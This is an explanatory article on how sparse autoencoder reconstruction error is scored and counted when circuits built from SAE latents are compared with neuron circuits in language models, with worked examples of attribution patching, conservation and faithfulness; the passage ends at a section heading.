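# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error in comparisons of latent circuits with neuron circuits

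## Neurons, sparse autoencoder latents and circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activity of a larger one as a weighted sum of learned directions, with only a few of the weights above zero at any moment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer what trained networks compute, use SAEs because the individual neurons of a language model are often hard to interpret. The difference between the original activity and the SAE's sum is a vector called the reconstruction error, which none of the learned directions accounts for.

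Reconstruction error becomes a practical problem when researchers compare SAE latents with neurons as the units of circuits, the small sets of a model's internal parts that produce a particular behaviour. A 2024 comparison heavily favoured SAEs, while one from 2026 found neurons about equal to them. In both, the researchers had to decide how to handle the error.

### Where neurons sit in a transformer

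A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds to it. A layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe both blocks as reading from the stream through a linear map and writing back by addition. If r is the stream after a layer, a the attention block's contribution and m the MLP's, then

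r(new) = r(old) + a + m.

Inside the MLP, one matrix projects the input up to a wider hidden vector, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden value separately, and a second matrix, the down-projection, returns the result to the width of the stream. (Many newer models use a gated version, in which each hidden value is the product of two projections, one of them passed through the nonlinearity.) A researcher can therefore read off a vector at four sites and call its coordinates neurons. The vector lengths below are for Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model from a family of open models that interpretability researchers often use.

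| Site | What the vector holds | Length in Pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The running sum of the embedding and all block outputs so far | 2,048 |
| Attention outputs | What the attention block adds to the stream | 2,048 |
| MLP activations | The MLP's hidden values, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection | 8,192 |
| MLP outputs | What the MLP adds to the stream | 2,048 |

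The word "neuron" fits some of these sites better than others. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour, so in theory the stream's individual coordinates have no special significance. This argument fails for MLP activations, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would change its output. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the stream's coordinates do have special significance in trained transformers. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one dimension at a time.

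### From neurons to latents

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition: a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. This can work as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

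Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without polysemantic neurons, but gave up because such neurons can give a lower loss even without superposition. Suppose one on-off neuron helps a model predict four equally likely outcomes, A to D. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three outcomes, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and looked for better directions after training.

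An SAE does this with one hidden layer. Given an activation vector x from one site, the encoder computes a list of numbers f, and the decoder turns them back into a vector x̂:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are learned matrices, b and c learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry fᵢ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of D, written vᵢ, is that latent's decoder direction. (Many papers call latents "features".) Training minimises

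‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. The directions vᵢ have length 1. Without that constraint, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, note, the SAE could escape the activity penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every vᵢ.

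Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents are easier to understand. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it. A model then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. On the residual stream of a small Pythia model, latents scored well above the stream's own coordinates and above the directions that standard statistical decompositions found. The advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the final layer.

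### The decomposition and its remainder

Writing ε for whatever the SAE misses gives the equation on which everything later depends:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The equation x = x̂ + ε holds exactly only because ε is defined as x − x̂. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. The model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and the SAEs have 64 latents for each dimension. They report that the error accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in x. Their appendix shows one site slightly outside that range, the attention outputs of layer 4, where the SAE explains 83 percent of the variance and leaves 17 percent as error.

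A two-dimensional example shows the difference between the bases. Let x = (3, 1). In the neuron basis, x is exactly 3 times (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1), so there is no error. Suppose an SAE with b = 0 has one active latent, with direction (0.8, 0.6) and activation 3. Its reconstruction is (2.4, 1.8), which leaves an error of (0.6, −0.8). This error has as many coordinates as x, and its squared length is a tenth of x's.

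The neurons at a site therefore form a complete basis, so their values determine the activation exactly for any input. SAE latents do not, even when there are many more latents than dimensions. Marks and colleagues used 32,768 latents for a 512-dimensional space, enough to reach any point if any number of them could be active with any coefficients. But the encoder computes the coefficients in a single pass, they cannot be negative, and the training penalty increases with latent activity. Sparsity therefore causes some error, and lowering λ to reduce it would make more latents active at once.

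### Circuits, nodes and mean ablation

A model's forward pass can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are intermediate values and whose edges show which values feed into which. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. It describes a circuit of 26 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) in GPT-2 small. This circuit finishes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary".

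Later work uses much finer nodes, such as single neurons or single latents, and usually treats the same unit at two token positions as two nodes. A latent that matters at both the subject and the last word of a sentence therefore counts twice toward the circuit's size. This suits sentences built from a template, where the third word, for example, always plays the same role. For ordinary text, Marks and colleagues sum a latent's effects over all positions and count the latent once. In either case, researchers usually build a circuit by estimating each node's effect on the output with an attribution formula and keeping the highest-scoring nodes.

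Researchers test whether a proposed circuit can perform a task by ablating, or switching off, all the other nodes. Wang and colleagues found that setting those nodes to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on a node's usual level as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a node's value with its average over a reference dataset. This removes the node's variation across inputs but preserves its usual level. Marks and colleagues take a separate average for each token position, so that an ablated node has a typical value for that position.

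*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) concedes that mean ablation can push a model into states it never enters in ordinary use, and that it is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. Mean ablation was still more demanding than activation patching, which replaces a node's value with its value on a different input. Activation patching gave good scores easily, but the circuits were unsatisfying. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that different ablation methods define different optimal circuits, so a circuit's score depends on the method as well as the circuit.

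### Subject-verb agreement

Most of the comparisons between latents and neurons use one task, choosing a verb that agrees in number with its subject. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that the task is appealing because its rule is simple to state but can't be applied just by counting which words tend to follow which, since the subject can be any distance from the verb. A model has to register the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position and favour the matching form.

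The inputs come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Marks and colleagues used four templates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses them, with 300 pairs per template for finding circuits and 40 for testing them.

| Template | Input and correct verb | Paired input and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
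| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

In the last two templates, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often choose the wrong verb form.

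The performance metric m is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form, averaged over the test inputs. Marks and colleagues describe their metric as a difference of log probabilities. The two are equal because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same term from both verbs' scores, and that term cancels in the difference.

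### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

Write m(M) for the full model's score, m(C) for the score with everything outside circuit C mean-ablated, and m(∅) for the score with every node ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Circuit completeness is the same fraction with the circuit's complement, M \ C, in place of C. In other words, researchers ablate the circuit, keep the rest, and see how much performance survives. An ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and circuit completeness 0. (The name is unfortunate, since a low number is good and the measure has nothing to do with a complete basis.)

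Suppose the correct verb's logit exceeds the incorrect verb's by 4.5 in the full model and by 0.5 in the fully ablated model. If the difference is 3.7 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.7 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the difference is 0.9 for the model without the circuit, circuit completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. A circuit with a difference of 4.9 would have a faithfulness of 1.1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) attributes scores above 1 to neurons outside the circuit that, on balance, suppress the right answer, so that ablating them increases the difference.

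The second measure, circuit completeness, detects redundant components that a circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit containing only one of them has perfect faithfulness but misses half the mechanism. Ablating it doesn't change the model's performance, so its completeness is 1. Real models have similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copied the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. Their own completeness test was stricter than the one now in use. It required the circuit and the model to stay similar after the removal of any subset of the circuit. Their circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's performance but failed this test for some subsets.

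Both fractions also depend on which nodes are candidates for ablation. Marks and colleagues start at layer 2, because earlier units mostly process specific words and the test sentences contain different words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same formula for arithmetic but leaves all attention heads and the MLP neurons of the first 16 layers intact, while its baseline ablates every head and MLP neuron. An empty circuit could then score above zero, because any component left intact can raise the score without adding to the circuit's size.

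To compare two bases, researchers rank the nodes in each, keep the top k, and plot faithfulness against k. The better basis reaches high faithfulness with fewer nodes. Each neuron is a single number, and keeping all the neurons reproduces the original model exactly. Keeping all the latents still leaves out the reconstruction error ε. If researchers ablate the error, the model runs on an approximation of its own activations, and faithfulness may never reach 1. If they keep it, the circuit includes error nodes that have no interpretation and that, in Pythia-70M, hold 512 numbers each, while a latent holds one.

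## How reconstruction error becomes a node with an attribution score

Researchers who keep the reconstruction error in a circuit need to score it on the same scale as the latents. Marks and colleagues do this by rewriting the model's computation so that the error at each site and token position is a separate variable, then scoring that variable with the formula they use for every other node.

### The effect of a single node

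Marks and colleagues start from a node's indirect effect. They take a clean input, such as "The teacher", and a patched input, "The teachers", and run the model on both. They then imagine running the clean input again with one node's value, a, overwritten by its value from the patched run. The indirect effect is the resulting change in the metric:

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to a(patch)) − m(clean input)

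Here, m is the log probability of the verb that fits the patched input minus the log probability of the verb that fits the clean input. A positive effect means overwriting the node moves the model towards "are".

An exact calculation takes one forward pass for every node, which is too slow for fine-grained nodes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a linear estimate:

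score(a) = g · (a(patch) − a(clean))

Here g is the gradient of m with respect to a on the clean input, the rate at which m changes as each number in a changes. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the model's output back to its input, gives the gradients of all nodes at once. So two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every node for a pair of inputs.

For a neuron or a latent, this score is the gradient times the change, both of which are single numbers. For an error node, both are vectors, so the score is their dot product.

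### Splicing the error into the forward pass

The original model has no latents or error nodes, so a backward pass through it gives no gradients for them directly. Marks and colleagues therefore splice them in. When the forward pass reaches a site with an SAE, they compute the latent activations fᵢ and the error ε from the activation x, and then make the replacement

x ← f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

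The right-hand side equals x, so the model's output stays the same. But PyTorch, the library that runs the model, records each operation for the backward pass, and this record now includes every fᵢ and ε.

The obvious way to write this in code fails. Call the vector that arrives at the site x(up) and the one that leaves it x(down). If the program computes the error by subtracting the reconstruction x̂ from x(up), then

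x(down) = x̂ + (x(up) − x̂).

Raising a latent's activation by 0.1 adds 0.1vᵢ to the first x̂ and subtracts 0.1vᵢ through the second. Nothing downstream changes, so every latent's gradient and score are zero.

Marks and colleagues fix this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant during the backward pass:

x(down) = x̂ + stopgrad(x(up) − x̂)

The gradient for latent i is now g · vᵢ, where g is the gradient of m with respect to x(down). This matches the intended experiment, in which one latent changes and the error stays at its clean value.

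However, the stop-gradient changes the gradient that reaches earlier layers. In the original model, x(down) is just x(up), so the gradient should pass through the site unchanged. With the error frozen, it can reach x(up) only through the SAE's decoder and encoder. In the earlier example, x = (3, 1) and a single latent has direction (0.8, 0.6) and no bias. Suppose the latent's activation is the dot product of its direction with x, and the gradient at x(down) is g = (2, 1). The latent's gradient is then 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. Going back through the encoder, x(up) receives 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32) instead of (2, 1). The missing (0.24, −0.32) would have come through the error.

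Because every layer has an SAE, these distortions would build up as the gradient passes back to the early layers. Marks and colleagues prevent this with a pass-through gradient. During the backward pass, they replace the gradient at x(up) with the gradient at x(down), so earlier nodes get the same gradients as in the unmodified model.

They also mention a simpler method, which they do not use. One can run the unmodified model, take the gradient g at x, and apply the chain rule by hand. The gradient for latent i is then g · vᵢ, and the gradient for the error is g.

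### Edges into error nodes

Marks and colleagues also score edges. An edge's score estimates how much an upstream node u affects the metric through its direct effect on a downstream node d. It is a product of three factors: the gradient of m with respect to d, the derivative of d with respect to u, and the change in u between the two inputs. Stop-gradients on all the nodes between u and d exclude the indirect routes. (In their 2024 version, Marks and colleagues instead subtracted the indirect routes for edges between residual stream sites, using products of derivatives.)

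If d is a latent, its derivative with respect to u takes one backward pass. If d is an error node in Pythia-70M, each of its 512 coordinates has its own derivative, so the direct method takes 512 passes. But the score needs only the product of the gradient of m with this matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian), and for any constant row vector A,

A · (∂ε/∂u) = ∂(A · ε)/∂u.

Marks and colleagues first run a backward pass to compute the gradient of m with respect to the error node. They hold that gradient constant as A, compute the single number A · ε, and run a second backward pass from it, so they need only two passes instead of 512.

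An upstream node's influence splits between the latent and the error. Suppose that, in the example, patching an upstream node adds (1, 0) to x. With g = (2, 1), this raises m by 2, to a linear approximation. The edge into the latent scores 1.76 and the edge into the error scores 0.24, which add up to 2.

### Conservation at one site

The node scores add up in a similar way. Write Δ for a patched value minus the clean one. The offset b is the same in both runs and cancels, so

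Δx = Δf₁v₁ + Δf₂v₂ + … + Δε.

Taking the dot product of both sides with g gives

g · Δx = (g · v₁)Δf₁ + (g · v₂)Δf₂ + … + g · Δε.

The terms on the right are the attribution patching scores of the latents and the error node. The left side, written out one coordinate at a time, is the sum of the neuron scores at the same site. The latent scores plus the error score therefore equal the sum of the neuron scores. This equality, called the conservation identity, holds for each pair of inputs and so for averages over pairs.

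In the example, let the patched activation be (1, 2). The latent's activation falls from 3 to 2.

| Node | Clean value | Patched value | Change | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Error | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.2, 1.6) | (2, 1) | −0.8 |

Both bases total −3. Omitting the error would leave out 0.8 of that, or 27 percent.

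The identity holds however poor the SAE is, even if its directions are random, because the error makes up the difference. A better SAE can change the division between latents and error. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with qualitatively better SAEs, and they suggest that this share could serve as a measure of SAE quality.

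The identity applies to one site at a time. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so adding scores across layers counts the same effect repeatedly. But the identity does extend from MLP activations to MLP outputs when only the down-projection lies between them. That step is linear, so the neuron scores for the activations have the same total as the latent and error scores for the output.

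The equality of the two totals also depends on having pairs of inputs. When Marks and colleagues have only single inputs, they score each node by the effect of setting it to zero. The neuron scores then add up to −g · x, but the latent and error scores add up to −g · (x − b), because the offset b stays in place when the latents and error are set to zero. The totals differ by g · b unless the researcher counts the offset as a node.

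### Why absolute scores are not comparable

Researchers usually care about the size of a score more than its sign, so it is tempting to add up absolute scores and ask what share the latents account for. Conservation does not protect this calculation. The error's −0.8 is the sum of −2.4 from its first coordinate and 1.6 from its second, and the two largely cancel. The example gives three different absolute totals for the same change in x:

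| Nodes counted | Signed total | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | −3 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Latent and error as one node | −3 | 2.2 + 0.8 = 3 |
| Latent and the error's two coordinates | −3 | 2.2 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 6.2 |

The latent accounts for 73 percent of the absolute total if the error is one node, but only 35 percent if each of the error's coordinates is a node. A single error node merges hundreds of coordinates. Merging nodes never increases the sum of absolute scores, and reduces it whenever the scores have different signs.

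Splitting the error into coordinates does not give the correct answer either. The error changes by (−1.2, 1.6), which is twice the unit vector (−0.6, 0.8). If one axis lay along that vector, only one coordinate of the error would change, with a score of −0.8, and there would be no scores of opposite sign to cancel. The sum of absolute scores therefore depends on the choice of axes and on how finely we divide the activation, so we cannot use it to show that one basis captures more of an effect than another.

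Cancellation can also affect which nodes enter a circuit. Marks and colleagues keep a node if the absolute value of its average score exceeds a threshold, which was 0.1 for one of their Pythia-70M circuits. At that threshold, an error node whose coordinates contribute −2.40 and 2.35 is excluded because its score is only −0.05. An error node with 512 coordinates that each contribute 0.001 scores 0.51 and is included, though no single coordinate would pass the threshold.

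A node's average score can also be misleadingly small because positive effects on some pairs of prompts cancel negative effects on others. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value for each pair before averaging, which makes them less likely to miss an important node. But conservation then fails, because absolute scores don't add up the way signed scores do.

### What integrated gradients changes

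Attribution patching uses the slope of m at the clean value only. If the slope changes on the way to the patched value, the estimate will be wrong. In their main experiments Marks and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, which averages the slope over N = 10 points on the straight line between the two values:

score(a) = (1/N) × [sum of the gradients at αa(clean) + (1 − α)a(patch)] · (a(patch) − a(clean)), with α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

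If only one node changes and N is very large, this average slope times the change equals the exact indirect effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Conservation still holds if a researcher moves all the latents and the error at a site together. In that case x moves in a straight line from its clean to its patched value, and every node uses the same average gradient, so the earlier derivation works with that average in place of g. If the researcher moves each node separately, the gradients come from different points and the totals generally differ.

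To see the difference, let m = x₁x₂ + x₁ − 2x₂. Its gradient at (3, 1) is (2, 1), as before. The table uses the same clean and patched activations and an N large enough for the average to be exact.

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron total | Latent | Error | Latent plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −4 | 1 | −3 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, all nodes together | −5 | 0 | −5 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
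| Integrated gradients, one node at a time | −4 | 1 | −3 | −1.72 | −2.72 | −4.44 |

Patching the whole vector changes m from 4 to −1, so the exact joint effect is −5. Moving the nodes together recovers this effect in both bases. Moving them one at a time gives each node's exact effect, but the sums differ because they leave out interactions between the nodes. Attribution patching conserves the total but greatly underestimates the error node's exact effect of −2.72.

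The formula in Arora and colleagues sets one node at a time. Marks and colleagues, however, report that the extra cost of integrated gradients grows with N and with the depth of the computation, and they don't mention the number of nodes. They also process nodes in parallel if none depends on another. This suggests that they move all the nodes at a site together, in which case their scores obey conservation at each site. (RelP, the gradient method that Arora and colleagues prefer, conserves the total from layer to layer by replacing nonlinear operations with linear ones in the backward pass.)

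### How well the estimates match exact patching

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching on 30 sentences with relative clauses. They plotted approximate against exact effects for individual latents and error nodes in each layer of Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was generally accurate for both kinds of node, though it sometimes underestimated the effect. It failed mainly in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. They adopted integrated gradients because it was much more accurate there.

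Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a likely explanation for the early-layer failures. If δ is the change in a node's value, the largest part of the estimate's error is usually

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. This term depends on how the slope of m changes across the rest of the network, and it grows with the square of the change. When the two inputs differ in one noun, early activations at that noun can change a great deal, and nearly the whole network lies downstream of them.

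Their measurements also show that the accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the kind of node. In most of these tests, they replaced one prompt token with a random one and compared the estimates with exact patching. Median errors were above 40 percent for whole residual stream and MLP output vectors, but only 4 to 7 percent for attention heads, which are also vectors. Single MLP activations had similarly low errors, while the same hidden values taken before the nonlinearity had errors of about a third.

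| Node | Models | Median error of attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Single MLP activation | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4.3%, 6.2% |
| Single MLP hidden value before the nonlinearity | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 32.8%, 35.2%, 35.4% |
| Attention head | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4.1%, 5.1%, 5.4%, 7.4% |
| Whole residual stream vector | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M | 42.1%, 45.4% |
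| Whole MLP output vector | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% |

Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 SAE latents per layer in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They found correlations with exact patching of 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. Neither layer is among the earliest of the model's 12, so these results don't contradict the failures that Marks and colleagues saw.

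Zhang and Wang did not test error nodes. An error node is usually much shorter than the activation it comes from, and the second-order term shrinks with the square of the change. Attribution patching is therefore probably more accurate for error nodes than for whole residual stream or MLP output vectors, though it may still be less accurate than for single latents. In that case, it would rank error nodes less reliably than latents when selecting nodes for the circuit. The plots from Marks and colleagues are reassuring on this point, but they cover one small model and one sentence structure.

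High average accuracy can also hide a few large errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error in a test on GPT-2. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways an important node can get a score near zero. One is saturation, where the slope at the clean value is almost zero even though a larger change would have a large effect. This often happens in attention, where a weight already close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes. The other is cancellation between a node's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the true effects are 1.00 and −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent changes it to −0.99 and reduces the total to 0.01.

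Estimates for edges can be worse. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact edge effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. Those edges did not involve SAEs, so the figures may not apply to edges into error nodes.

Integrated gradients does not always solve the problem either. Zhang and Wang tested it on attention heads, measuring the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects as a percentage of the range of true effects. With ten steps, integrated gradients reduced this error from 18 to 3 percent for GPT-2 on the names task, but only from 69 to 64 percent for Pythia-410M on factual recall. For Pythia-410M on the names task, the error was 17.3 percent with ten steps and 18.5 percent with 35. In theory more steps should bring the estimate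 closer to exact patching, so the remaining error there must have some other cause. Researchers can check the nodes that matter most, including the largest error nodes, by patching them exactly, which takes one forward pass per node for each pair of inputs.

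## Rules for counting the error and how each biases the comparison

An attribution score estimates how much an error node matters, but not how many nodes the error should count as. Marks and colleagues concede that comparing a coarse error node with a single neuron is unfair, so they also plot results for circuits without error nodes. But the error can be left out in several ways, and they don't all bias the comparison in the same direction.

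### What "leaving the error out" can mean

A researcher can remove the error from the computation by setting ε to zero or to its mean. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) defines an "SAE-based proxy" that sets ε to zero by replacing the activation x at one layer with the reconstruction x̂ and running the rest of the model on x̂. In a circuit test, the mean is more natural because every other excluded node is also set to its mean. The two versions differ if the average error isn't zero, for example because the SAE consistently underestimates its latents' activations. Both remove any information ε carried about the particular input, and no choice of latents can restore it.

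A researcher can also keep the error in the computation but leave it out of the node count. Li and Subramani (2026) do this for Gemma-2-2B in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They insert an SAE and its error into the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers, but their circuits contain only latents. On the paper's prompts, the SAEs leave between 6 percent (layer 0) and 53 percent (layer 22) of the variance unexplained. The error terms carry all of this variance through the model without adding to any circuit's size.

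Finally, a researcher can change the denominator. Faithfulness normally divides by m(M) − m(∅), where M is the original model. Write M̂ for the SAE-substituted model, which runs on reconstructions alone. Then

faithfulness to M̂ = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M̂) − m(∅)).

A circuit containing every latent now scores 1 however poor the SAE is. The score is a reasonable measure of how well a circuit explains M̂, but M̂ may be much worse at the task than M.

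If the error counts, it can count as one node or as one node per coordinate. Arora and colleagues use the one-node rule and include the error in a circuit if the error's score passes the threshold.

### One example under every rule

This example uses invented numbers for one site with 15 coordinates at one token position, and assumes that nodes' effects add up. The whole activation has an effect of 10 on the metric, relative to the fully ablated state. In the SAE basis, four latents contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the error contributes 2. In the neuron basis, five neurons contribute 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the other ten contribute 0.2 each. The table shows how many nodes it takes to reach 80 or 90 percent faithfulness, which under most of the rules means an effect of 8 or 9.

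| Basis and rule | Nodes for 80% | Nodes for 90% | How the circuit reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 5 | 10 | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + (5 × 0.2) = 9 |
| Neurons, ten smallest merged into one node | 4 | 5 | 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9 |
| Latents, error as one node | 3 | 4 | 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 |
| Latents, error kept but not counted | 2 | 3 | 4 + 2 + 1, plus 2 from the error |
| Latents, error ablated | 4 | Never | All four latents reach only 8 |
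| Latents, error charged at its 15 coordinates | 4 | 18 | 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9, from 3 latents and 15 coordinates |
| Latents, denominator reset to 8 | 3 | 4 | The target falls to 7.2, and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 just misses it |

Every latent row uses the same SAE and model, yet the latents need 3, 4 or 18 nodes to reach 90 percent faithfulness, or never reach it, depending on how the error is counted. The neurons need 10. The comparison also depends on the faithfulness target. With the error ablated, the latents need 4 nodes to reach 80 percent and the neurons need 5, but the latents never reach 90 percent. A single point on the faithfulness curve can therefore be misleading, and it helps to know the highest faithfulness the latents can reach without the error.

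The row with merged neurons is the fairest comparison for the one-node rule. An error node combines many small contributions, and ordinary neuron circuits have no such node. When the neurons get one too, they need 5 nodes instead of 10, and the latents' lead shrinks from six nodes to one. Most of the lead in this example therefore came from combining contributions, not from the latents themselves. The proportions could be quite different in a real model, but a comparison in which only one basis has a combined node can't separate the two effects.

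There has to be some limit on what goes into a bundle, though, because a researcher who merges all 15 neurons gets a perfectly faithful circuit with one node. The same thing happens with an SAE whose reconstruction is the same vector for every input. The error then accounts for the entire effect, and the error node alone has a faithfulness of 1. If the error is included but not counted, the circuit has a node count of zero. Under both rules, a worse SAE can produce a smaller circuit, so a node count is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how much of the effect comes from the error.

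Counting every coordinate of the error as a node has the opposite problem. All 15 neurons together are perfectly faithful, so a latent circuit that counts the error as 15 nodes can never be smaller than the full set of neurons. A milder rule would count only the error coordinates included in the circuit. If the error's effect is spread evenly, each coordinate contributes about 0.13, and the smallest circuit has four latents and eight coordinates, or 12 nodes. If one coordinate carries the whole effect, 4 nodes are enough. Like the sum of absolute scores, this count depends on the choice of axes.

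The free rule also does not specify whether the baseline m(∅) ablates the error. The answer of 3 latents assumes that it does. If the error stays in the baseline too, it adds 2 to every score in the faithfulness formula and cancels out. Faithfulness is then the latents' contribution divided by 8, so the circuit needs 4 latents, as it does with the reset denominator.

### The inflation argument

The suspicion that the error inflates the advantage of latents rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

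1. All the neurons at a site together reproduce the model exactly.
2. All the latents at a site together do not.
3. A latent circuit with very high faithfulness must therefore rely on the error, or on a denominator that is easier to match.
4. If the node count hides this, latents look cheaper than they are.

Premise 1 is true of each site, but neuron circuits often cover only some sites. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, for example, contain only MLP activations. If a faithfulness test ablates MLP neurons and leaves attention intact, the attention blocks help the neuron circuit without counting towards its size. An SAE on the residual stream has no such advantage, because everything the model computes passes through that site. A comparison across sites can therefore be biased towards neurons, for much the same reason that keeping the SAE error without counting it biases the comparison towards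 latents.

Premise 2 is almost always true as a statement about vectors, but we can't infer from it how much the error matters for the task. An error that holds half the variance could have no effect on the choice of verb if it varies only in directions that don't affect the metric, while a small error could matter a great deal. The evidence suggests that the site makes a big difference. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that ablating the residual stream error nodes in a Gemma-2 2B agreement circuit completely destroyed the model's performance. Marks and colleagues found that removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage than removing the residual stream errors.

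Premise 3 can fail when some latents suppress the right answer. Suppose that latents contribute 5, 4, 1 and −2, and the error contributes 2, for a total of 10. The three positive latents also add up to 10, so they have a faithfulness of 1 without the error. This happens because faithfulness compares only the scores of the circuit and the model, not how they reach them. The premise also concerns very high faithfulness, whereas the latents in the main example reach 80 percent on their own.

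The conclusion assumes there is a correct way to count the error. A defender of SAEs could reply that the error isn't part of the explanation. Marks and colleagues describe it as "error components not yet captured by our SAEs". On that view, the number of latents measures how much a person has to interpret, the error's share measures how much remains unexplained, and the two shouldn't be added together. (Attribution graphs built from transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP blocks, come with scores that track the error's share in this way.) The reply seems right, but it requires comparing latents and neurons where they explain the same amount of the effect. In the example, the free-error circuit explains 7 of the 10 units with three latents, and four neurons explain the same amount, so the latents' advantage is again only one node.

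The number of error nodes a count can leave out also depends on the number of SAEs. Marks and colleagues use three SAEs per layer in Pythia-70M and evaluate circuits from layer 2 onwards, which leaves four layers. A sentence of six tokens then has 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 error nodes. If a circuit has 100 latents and uses all of these errors, the free rule leaves out 72 of its 172 nodes. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs only in the residual stream and only at intervals, which gives far fewer error nodes for a model of the same depth.

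### When the test ablates the circuit

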